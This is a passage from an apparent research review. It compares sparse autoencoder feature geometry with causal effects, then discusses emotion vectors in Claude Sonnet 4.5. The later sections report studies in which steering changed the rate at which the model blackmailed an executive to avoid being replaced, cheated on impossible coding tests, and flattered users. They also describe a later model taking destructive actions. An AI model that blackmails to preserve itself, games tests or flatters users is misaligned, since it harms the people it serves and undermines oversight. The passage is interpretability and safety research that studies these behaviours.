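The evidence is weaker for larger models because the experiments on them measured only which items were close together, although the paper's abstract says that ablation separates content from style in vision models and syntax from meaning in language models. In the vision transformer Swin-Base, an image's neighbours in the style subspace shared its style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace did. With groups of neurons, the ratio was only 1.1. As a next step, Saha and colleagues propose removing the content subspace and checking whether the model can no longer recognise objects but can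 still judge textures.

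## Sparse autoencoder features: similar directions and different effects

Removing a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) always shifts the reconstructed vector in the same direction, but the resulting change in the model's output can point in many directions, depending on the prompt. If the effects of two features vary in this way, it is hard to say whether the features have the same function.

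An SAE's encoder determines how strongly each feature is active. In the simplest design, it takes the dot product of the model's internal vector with the feature's encoder weights, adds a constant, and sets negative results to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest results. The decoder then sums the features' directions, weighted by these strengths. Researchers who compare features by cosine similarity usually compare these decoder directions.

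The decoder adds up feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, so removing feature j changes the reconstruction by −fⱼdⱼ. The strength fⱼ varies from token to token, while the direction dⱼ is fixed. The effect on the output also depends on the rest of the prompt, which the later layers process along with the changed vector. Suppose these layers copy a word from earlier in the prompt whenever feature j is active. If that word is "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, removing the feature lowers the score for "apple" in the first and "car" in the second. If these were the only two scores, the effects might be (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which are perpendicular even though the internal vector changed in the same direction both times.

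### Clouds of effects

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured such effects in Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs for the residual stream after layer 12. They compared three types with about 65,000 features each: ReLU, TopK, and Matryoshka Batch TopK, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. For feature j in prompt c, the effect is

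Δⱼ(c) = (logits without feature j) − (logits with feature j),

where the logits are the model's scores for every possible next token. Both runs replace the original internal vector with the SAE's reconstruction, so the SAE's errors don't count as part of the effect. The effects from up to 64 prompts make up the feature's effect cloud.

Hoang and colleagues borrowed two terms from programming. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word. They looked for these features with five tasks:

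- Literal Sequence Copying repeats a run of random words, and the model has to give the word that followed it the first time.
- Word Content assigns a label to a set of trigger words, and the model has to give the label when they appear in a new list.
- PrOntoQA gives rules about made-up categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", and the model has to complete a rule.
- Token Translation gives a few translated words, and the model has to translate another.
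- RAVEL asks which country a city is in.

For the first four tasks, they selected features that were active at the last token in at least 90% of examples and were consistently active across versions of the prompt. This gave 4 to 78 features for each task and SAE. They treated these as pointer-like, although translation also draws on stored knowledge. For RAVEL, they trained a mask to find features that could change the country in the model's answer when copied from a prompt about another city. This gave 2,828 to 12,900 value-like features per SAE.

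They then scaled every effect to length 1 and looked for the following patterns, in this order:

1. One direction: the average cosine between effects from different prompts is at least 0.8.
2. One axis: the effects lie mostly along one line, with at least 15% of them pointing each way.
3. Several directions: the effects form two to four groups, with an average cosine of at least 0.7 within each.
4. A few dimensions: two, three, four or eight dimensions account for at least 90% of the effects' total squared length, or two to four account for at least 80% of the variation around the average effect.

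The second and fourth patterns also had to meet conditions on how the effects were spread. If a cloud failed every test, Hoang and colleagues recorded the nearest looser pattern, such as effects spread over many dimensions. Clouds that also failed the looser criteria count as undefined.

| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
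|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| One axis or several directions | 0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| A few dimensions | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Diffuse | 31.0% | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% |
| Undefined | 66.5% | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% |
| Number of features | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |

The table leaves out the 45% of value-like features that had fewer than eight measurable effects. A pointer-like feature counts once for each task it appears in.

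Hardly any features had a single output direction. Value-like features, which have a fixed meaning, were no more likely to have one, since only 25 of 10,632 did, compared with 3 of 239 pointer-like features. But the effects of value-like features were much more often confined to a few dimensions. Hoang and colleagues' explanation is that a copying feature has to raise the score of a different word in each prompt, while a feature for France should affect a limited set of related words.

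The number of prompts may explain part of this difference. Eight effects always fit within eight dimensions, so they would pass the fourth test even if they were all perpendicular. Many value-like features probably had close to the minimum of eight prompts, since almost half of those selected fell below it. The pointer-like features were active in nearly every prompt, so they should have had close to the full 64. Hoang and colleagues group three, four and eight dimensions into one class. That class contains about two-thirds of the value-like features in the "few dimensions" row, so their totals don't show how many passed because they had so few prompts.

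A feature can matter to the model without having a stable output direction. When Hoang and colleagues removed the nine TopK features selected for Word Content, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4% on examples the model had previously answered correctly. Removing nine other features with similar frequency and strength reduced it only to 93.6%, averaged over 20 such sets. None of the nine selected features had a single output direction. Five were undefined, three were diffuse, and one had effects within a few dimensions. The experiment removed all nine together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

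Across all 12 combinations of in-context task and SAE, removing the selected features lowered accuracy more than removing the controls. The smallest drop was for copying with the ReLU SAE, where accuracy was 95.7% after removing the selected features and 98.3% after removing controls. Some features were selected for several tasks. In the TopK SAE, four of the five copying features were among the nine selected for Word Content.

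### Matched features that are never active

A feature's decoder direction also doesn't determine when the feature is active. Suppose two features have the decoder direction (1, 0), but the first has encoder weights (0, 1) and the second has (0, −1). With no added constant, the first is active only when the internal vector's second coordinate is positive, and the second only when it is negative. The features are never active together, even though their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 1.

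*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studies this problem in a small artificial network, where the correct directions are known. The network compressed 32 input values into 8 numbers and reconstructed them. Each input was zero 95% of the time, and training penalized errors on some inputs more than on others. The trained network dropped the 10 least important inputs and represented each of the other 22 by a direction.

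Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 features each on the network's internal vectors. One kept up to 4 features active at a time. Bal made the other deliberately poor by letting it keep up to 13 active. Bal matched each input with the SAE feature whose decoder direction had the largest absolute cosine with it, and counted a value of at least 0.9 as a recovery.

To test a match, Bal turned on one input, removed the matched feature, and divided the drop in that input's output by the average change in the other outputs. This ratio, the ablation specificity, is high if removing the feature mainly affects that input's output. The median was 169 for the better SAE and 0 for the poor one. Across both SAEs, the correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of the specificity was 0.657, so closer matches tended to have more specific effects.

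In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active in 500 samples containing their input, so removing them had no effect, even though one had a cosine similarity of 0.92. The paper's abstract says all 17 passed the 0.9 threshold, but SAEs with this setting recovered only about 11% of the inputs, so most of the 17 must have been poor matches. In the better SAE, 2 of the 22 matched features were inert despite cosine similarities above 0.9999.

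Bal then repeated the experiment with tighter control over randomness and traced the inert matches to pairs of inputs with opposite directions. For example, inputs 1 and 8 had a cosine of −0.9998, and the better SAE used the same feature for both. Its encoder sets negative results to zero, so the feature was active in every sample with input 1 and in none with input 8. Such pairs accounted for all five recovered but inert matches in this second run, two in the better SAE and three in the poor one. They counted as matches only because Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, so they are weak evidence against methods that take the sign into account.

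A feature that is useless for detecting an input can still steer the model's output for it. The shared feature didn't help detect input 8, but when Bal forced the feature to a negative value, which its encoder never produces, the output for input 8 rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs.

Among active matched features, the correlation between cosine and specificity was 0.859 in the better SAE and 0.471 in the poor one. Cosine was therefore less reliable in the poor SAE, where a check was most needed. These numbers depend heavily on the training run, though, and in this run the poor SAE recovered 18 of the 22 inputs.

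Evidence from a real language model is more limited. Bal estimated directions for 83 concepts from prompts that did or did not involve them, then compared these directions with the features of an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Only seven concepts matched a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of these seven features was never active on prompts about its concept. A single feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

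*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defends decoder cosine similarity as a way to find redundant features, arguing that encoder weights act as gates while decoder weights define what a feature adds to the residual stream. This is compatible with Bal's inert matches, which concern when a feature is active rather than what it adds.

### Training the SAE again

The features available to compare depend partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

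Two SAEs for the small model Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared only 42% of their features. Two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features had clear interpretations, so they were not just noise. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

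In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and a feature had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. Most features reappeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because they used a different model and compared only decoder directions.

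Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. But the unstable features of different SAEs spanned similar subspaces, so the SAEs seem to have represented the same region with different sets of directions. This resembles the linear networks that compute the same function with different hidden vectors.

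An SAE can reconstruct well without finding reproducible features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 2 2B SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was nearly as good as with 500 million, but only 2% of features had a strict match. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A feature's nearest neighbours could therefore differ between SAEs for the same language model.

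### One concept spread over several features

Some of this instability may arise because an SAE can divide a continuous concept in many ways. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts such as years, colours and temperatures, whose vectors, like those for months, form curves or surfaces. An SAE could represent such a shape with a small, fixed group of features whose directions span it, or it could tile the shape, with different features active on different parts.

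In SAEs for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that concepts were mostly covered by many partly redundant features. Reconstructing a concept took far more features than the number of dimensions in the shape it forms in the model's activations. For calendar years, some features responded to particular decades, while others responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years. Two neighbouring features may therefore represent parts of one concept rather than two related concepts.

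Fragments need not be neighbours, either. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three features for each of three concepts (colours, weekdays and temperature) and checked which measures could sort them by concept. Decoder cosine failed. Measures of how often features were active together worked better, including one based on the Ising model from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ ).

Each sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often the feature is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together after allowing for all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Strong couplings of either sign can link fragments. For example, a feature for Monday and one for Tuesday may rarely be active on the same token because they cover different parts of the same circle. The lobes of co-active features, by contrast,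 grouped features that tended to be active in the same stretch of text.

The comparison covers only nine features, which Bhalla and colleagues chose using the known concepts. Still, their account fits the reproducible subspaces, since two SAEs could cover the same curve with different features. They also suggest that steering with a single feature is often unreliable because strengthening that feature can push the internal vector off the curve instead of along it.

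### Measuring similar effects

Researchers can also compare two features by what happens when each is removed. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) define the causal similarity of features j and k as

S(j, k) = mean(eⱼ · eₖ) / √( mean(‖eⱼ‖²) · mean(‖eₖ‖²) ),

where eⱼ is the change in the output when feature j is removed from a given input, and the means run over many inputs. If the later layers act like a fixed matrix J, this simplifies to

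S(j, k) = (co-activation of j and k) × (cosine between Jdⱼ and Jdₖ).

Co-activation is 0 if the features are never active on the same input and 1 if their strengths are always proportional. The second factor compares the directions after the later layers have transformed them. In the linear network, the readout turned hidden vectors with a cosine of 0.9 into perpendicular outputs. Two features with those directions would have a causal similarity of 0 even if they were always active together. Later layers could also turn perpendicular directions into the same output.

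In a real language model, the later layers respond differently to different prompts, so the simplified formula is only a rough guide. The full definition still works because it compares the two effects within each prompt before averaging. Suppose two copying features both lower the score for "apple" in one prompt and for "car" in another. Each feature's effects form a diffuse cloud, but the two features have the same effect in every prompt, so their causal similarity is 1. Comparing the shapes of the two clouds would not show that the effects match prompt by prompt.

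The measure misses similarities between features that are active on different inputs. One feature might do the same job in English texts that another does in French, and the pair would still score 0 because no input activates both. To compare them, an experimenter could add each direction at the same strength on the same prompts. But Bal's opposite pairs show that steering can produce effects that the feature never has when the model runs normally.

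Experiments suggest that similar directions help predict whether one feature affects another, but many strong effects occur without them. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* examined how features in one block's update to the residual stream of Pythia 160M affected features in the result. It considered about 263,000 candidate combinations of an update feature, a feature already in the stream, and a target feature in the result. Removing the update feature had a strong effect on the target in 14.5% of all combinations, and in 70% of those where the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. But in 88% of the combinations with strong effects, neither the update feature nor the feature already in the stream had a cosine similarity that high with the target. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, the corresponding share was 54%.

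Tiwari and colleagues found a similar gap for their truthfulness probe. Removing the 16 SAE features closest to the probe's direction had only about a third of the effect of removing the whole direction.

None of these experiments tests whether neighbouring features in the same SAE have similar effects. Hoang and colleagues compared each feature's effects across prompts, and Suvorikova and colleagues used co-activation instead of causal similarity. A direct test would compare a feature's causal similarity to its nearest neighbours by direction with its causal similarity to distant features that co-activate with it just as often. If the neighbours scored no higher, their closeness would add no information about their effects beyond what co-activation already provides.

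## Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Comparing the positions of vectors with their effects requires many vectors from one model and the results of steering with them. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides much of this for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Sofroniew and colleagues extracted 171 "emotion vectors", directions that each stand for an emotion word. They mapped these vectors and steered the model with some of them. They draw no conclusion about whether the model feels anything.

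### From stories to vectors

Claude wrote the source material itself. For each emotion, it wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as an eviction notice or a cancelled surprise party, about a character with that emotion. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story about fear might mention shaking hands instead. Sofroniew and colleagues ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over each one, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be clear. The vector for an emotion e is

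v(e) = (average over stories about e) − (average over all emotions).

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common. To remove other confounds, the researchers ran the model on dialogues with no emotional content and found the principal components that accounted for half the variance in its activations. They then subtracted the part of each emotion vector along those components. Their main findings also held without this step.

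This procedure can't remove a confound that accompanies one emotion. The topics are the same for all 171 emotions, but the characters in the stories about desperation often have few options left. One is about to be arrested, and another has bounced a rent cheque. So the "desperate" vector could represent running out of options as much as the emotion itself.

The vectors reflect more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg, although the messages differed by only one digit.

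### A map like the human one

Emotions with similar meanings have similar vectors. Fear is close to anxiety and sadness to grief, while joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity. Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten clusters with k-means and got groups such as Exuberant Joy, Hostile Anger, and Fear and Overwhelm.

The first two principal components account for about 26% and 15% of the variance. Sofroniew and colleagues compared these components with people's ratings of 45 of the emotions. The first component had a correlation of 0.81 with valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal (how intense it is).

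By itself, this shows only that the vectors preserve similarities people also see. People write about being afraid and being scared in much the same words, so co-occurrence could produce this map, as it produces the circle of months. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by the map and expected a simple embedding model to give a similar one.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, checked how much of the map exists before the network does any computation. Hollowell used the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant, and 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell made one set of emotion vectors from layer 31 of 46 and another from the fixed input vectors for the tokens in the same stories.

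| | Input vectors | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Correlation with human valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Close neighbours and much of the valence axis are thus already present in the input vectors. Arousal appears mostly in later layers, but the result depends on which emotions are included. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43, and Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated. The clusters also depend partly on the random starting points for k-means. Across different starts, the average agreement between two clusterings was 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means the clusterings are identical.

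Hollowell also found that the cosine between two vectors predicted how closely their activity matched across the tokens of ordinary text, with a correlation of 0.91. Much of this is expected mathematically, because if a model's internal vectors spread equally in all directions, the correlation between the activity of two emotion vectors would equal their cosine. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used pairwise distances and found valence and arousal in three other open-weight models. These replications support the map, but they do not show what Gemma's emotion vectors do, because Hollowell did not steer the model.

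### Steering preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether the vectors affect what Claude says it prefers. They asked the model to choose between the activities in every pair from a list of 64, then gave each activity an Elo score, a chess-style rating that rises with each win. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" vector was more active on their descriptions (a correlation of 0.71) and lower when the "hostile" vector was more active (−0.74).

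They then added one emotion vector at a time to the descriptions of half the activities, at a strength of 0.5 times the average length of the residual stream vector. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points turns an even contest into a 77% chance of winning. Across the 35 vectors they tried, a vector's steering effect had a correlation of 0.85 with its original correlation with preference.

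Comparing layers gives another example of information that can be decoded but has little effect. The activity of the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors correlated with preference about equally well at all depths, but steering with them had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

Steering at a strength of 0.5 weakens this experiment because it may change what the model takes the activity to be. The unsteered model refused when asked to describe defrauding elderly people. When steered with "blissful" at 0.3, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about making someone's day brighter. Some of the gain in Elo could therefore come from the model choosing what is effectively a different activity.

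### Blackmail at different doses

The tests of misbehaviour used much lower strengths, up to 0.1 in either direction. In one scenario, Claude plays an email assistant called Alex, which learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone. The percentages below are for a strength of 0.05.

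| Steering | Cluster of the vector | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Add "desperate" | Despair and Shame | 72% |
| Subtract "desperate" | Despair and Shame | 0% |
| Add "calm" | Peaceful Contentment | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | Peaceful Contentment | 66% |
| Add "sad" | Despair and Shame | Falls |
| Add "happy" | Exuberant Joy | Falls |
| Add "angry" | Hostile Anger | Rises up to a strength of about 0.025, then falls |
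| Subtract "nervous" | Fear and Overwhelm | Rises |

A reader of the map would correctly guess the results for "desperate" and "calm", but not most of the others. "Desperate" raises the blackmail rate and "sad" lowers it, even though they are in the same cluster. "Happy" also lowers the rate, despite having the opposite valence to "sad". "Calm" and "nervous" are nearly opposite in meaning, yet subtracting either one leads to more blackmail. With "nervous" subtracted, the model showed few moral reservations and argued confidently that blackmail was justified.

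Sharing a cluster is only rough evidence that "desperate" and "sad" are close. The Despair and Shame cluster has 32 members, including "nostalgic" and "infatuated", so the two may not be near neighbours. The results for "happy" and "sad" do show that whether a push of this size raises the blackmail rate depends on its direction.

The blackmail rate drops at high doses of "angry" because the model misuses the secret in another way. At a strength of 0.1, it told the whole company about the affair, which does not count as blackmail. Subtracting "calm" at 0.1 often had the same result. A measure that counted any harmful use of the secret might rise more steadily with the dose.

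### Cheating and flattery

Reward hacking means passing a test without doing the task it is supposed to check. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. When they raised the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to 0.1, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70%. The same change to the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. The pattern was fairly consistent across tasks.

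"Desperate" and "calm" did not have opposite effects on how the model wrote, even though adding one and subtracting the other raised its cheating rate equally in one task. The model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. It cheated in 30% of runs without steering and in every run after the researchers either added "desperate" or subtracted "calm" at 0.05. In the published example with "desperate" added, its reasoning was composed. With "calm" subtracted, it wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asked whether it was supposed to cheat.

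Valence was a better guide to the effects on sycophancy, which is agreeing with users when they are wrong. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector increased sycophancy, although the three come from different clusters. Subtracting them reduced sycophancy but made the model harsher. When a user said that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely disagreed, while the model steered with "loving" at a strength of 0.1 told the user not to fear their "gift". Adding "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made the model harsher, but the effect on sycophancy varied with the steering strength.

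### Why similar vectors can have different effects

A simple approximation accounts for many of these results. If the strength s is small, adding a vector v changes the rate of a behaviour by about

s · (g · v),

where g is the direction in which the rate rises fastest. The cosine between two emotion vectors does not include g. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.9 are 26 degrees apart, and if g is nearly perpendicular to both, one can raise the rate while the other lowers it. Each effect can then be up to about 22% of the largest that a vector of that length could have. Two vectors with a cosine of −0.5 can also both lower the rate, as "happy" and "sad" did, if g points away from both.

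The map is more useful when g lies along one of its main axes, and for preferences g probably lies largely along valence. The correlation between an emotion's valence, as rated by Claude, and how well its vector tracked preference was 0.76. The correlation between tracking and the effect of steering was 0.85. If both figures hold for the same emotions, the correlation between valence and the effect of steering could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.99.

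The approximation also implies that adding and subtracting the same vector have opposite effects, but this can fail at higher steering strengths. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), steering towards positive valence raised the arousal of a model's responses by 0.49, and steering towards negative valence raised it by 0.22, perhaps because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant writing both tend to be intense.

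Context also matters for emotion vectors, as it does for sparse autoencoder features. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude how an unnamed man felt, adding an emotion vector made the matching word more likely and the other emotion words less likely. When they asked Claude how it felt, adding the "loving" vector also made "happy" and "proud" more likely, and adding the "sad" vector made "loving" more likely.

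Sofroniew and colleagues did not directly test whether closer emotion vectors have more similar effects, but their 35 vectors would be enough for a first test. An experimenter would steer with each vector at several low strengths, in both directions, and record its effects on preferences, blackmail, reward hacking, sycophancy and harshness. They would then calculate, over all 595 pairs of vectors, the correlation between cosine similarity and similarity of effects. Shuffling the emotion names would show what correlation to expect by chance, and steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much the model changes regardless of direction. The most informative comparison would be among emotions with similar valence and arousal. If closer vectors still had more similar effects there, the finer details of the vectors' geometry would also predict behaviour.

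### One map, two sets of vectors

A second set of experiments shows that the similarities among vectors may reveal little about what the vectors do. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. For each emotion, they extracted one vector for when the current speaker had it and another for when the other speaker had it. The two vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular, but the pairwise cosines among all 171 emotions were very similar in both sets.

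The researchers then steered the model's reply to a plain greeting. With the current speaker's "afraid" vector, the reply included "Please, I need help." With the other speaker's "afraid" vector, it included "You're safe." The current speaker's vectors therefore seem to express emotions and the other speaker's vectors seem to respond to them, a difference that can't be inferred from the distances within either set.

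Cosines between the current speaker's and the other speaker's emotion vectors were more informative. The closest match to the other speaker's "angry" vector was the current speaker's "sorry" vector, with a cosine of 0.36, and steering with the "angry" vector made the model apologise. But these comparisons cover six emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues chose because steering with them had clear effects, so they don't show how often cosines agree with steering effects.

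### Whether the labels are right

Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour without showing that it is labelled correctly. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the vectors may track situations, such as having few options left, rather than emotions. People describe these situations in emotional terms, so a vector from emotional stories would partly align with a vector for the situation, and steering with it would affect behaviour through this overlap.

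The main evidence comes from Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Adding vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while vectors for negative emotions made them less common. A vector for perfectionism, a character trait, also made them less common. Peiris suggests that the negative-emotion and perfectionism vectors both make the model treat the situation as one that calls for care.

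The geometry would have predicted this result poorly. The emotion vectors nearest to a sparse autoencoder feature that Anthropic found for unsafe and risky code were negative and high in arousal, which could suggest that those emotions promote destructive actions. But the cosine similarities were only about 0.13, so less than 2% of the feature's squared length lies along any one of these vectors. The feature might also represent recognising a risk, which would fit with more caution.

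Other parts of Peiris's argument are weaker. Mythos Preview's "satisfied" vector became more active as the model presented a wrong answer to an impossible proof task. Peiris thinks this would be odd if the vectors represented emotions, but people are often satisfied with proofs they wrongly believe. Peiris also writes that steering with "desperate" changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found a large change in behaviour, and in their example the tone stayed calm.

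Experiments on open models also leave the labels in doubt. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, extracted eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models. Probes using only these directions told positive tweets from negative ones with 89% and 91% accuracy. They then removed the space spanned by the directions and, for comparison, random spaces, matching the size of the change. Removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than removing random spaces in the smaller model, and by 1.1 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in each model, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

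The emotion directions therefore contained a lot of information about sentiment, but removing them did only slightly more damage than removing random ones. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that even this extra damage could come from general sentiment that the directions share. They tested far smaller models than Claude on a classification task, so the result does not contradict the large effects on blackmail and cheating.

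To test the label "desperate", researchers could write stories that separate the emotion from the situation. Some characters would be calm with no options left, and others would be desperate with several good options. Averaging over each set of stories would give one vector for desperation and another for a lack of options. If only the second made Claude cheat more, the original vector's effect would be due to the situation.
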